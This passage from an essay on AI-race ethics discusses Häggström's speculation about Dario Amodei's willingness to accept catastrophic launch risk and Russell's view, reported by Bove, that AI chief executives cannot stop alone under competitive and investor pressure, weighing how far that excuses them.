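At a risk of 50 per cent, he would stake his own life on a launch that was not worth the risk for nearly everyone else. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Anthropic's Dario Amodei more than money does. This is speculation about another man's motives, which Häggström had earlier called a fraught exercise. But whatever Amodei's motives, a founder's willingness to take a risk is poor evidence that other people should take it too.

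Bove reports that Russell believes each leading chief executive would like to stop but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake him and investors would remove him. If a rival would create the same danger anyway, a company that goes ahead adds less to the total risk and may be somewhat less culpable. But if a rival only might do so, competitive and investor pressure explains the company's decision but does not excuse it.
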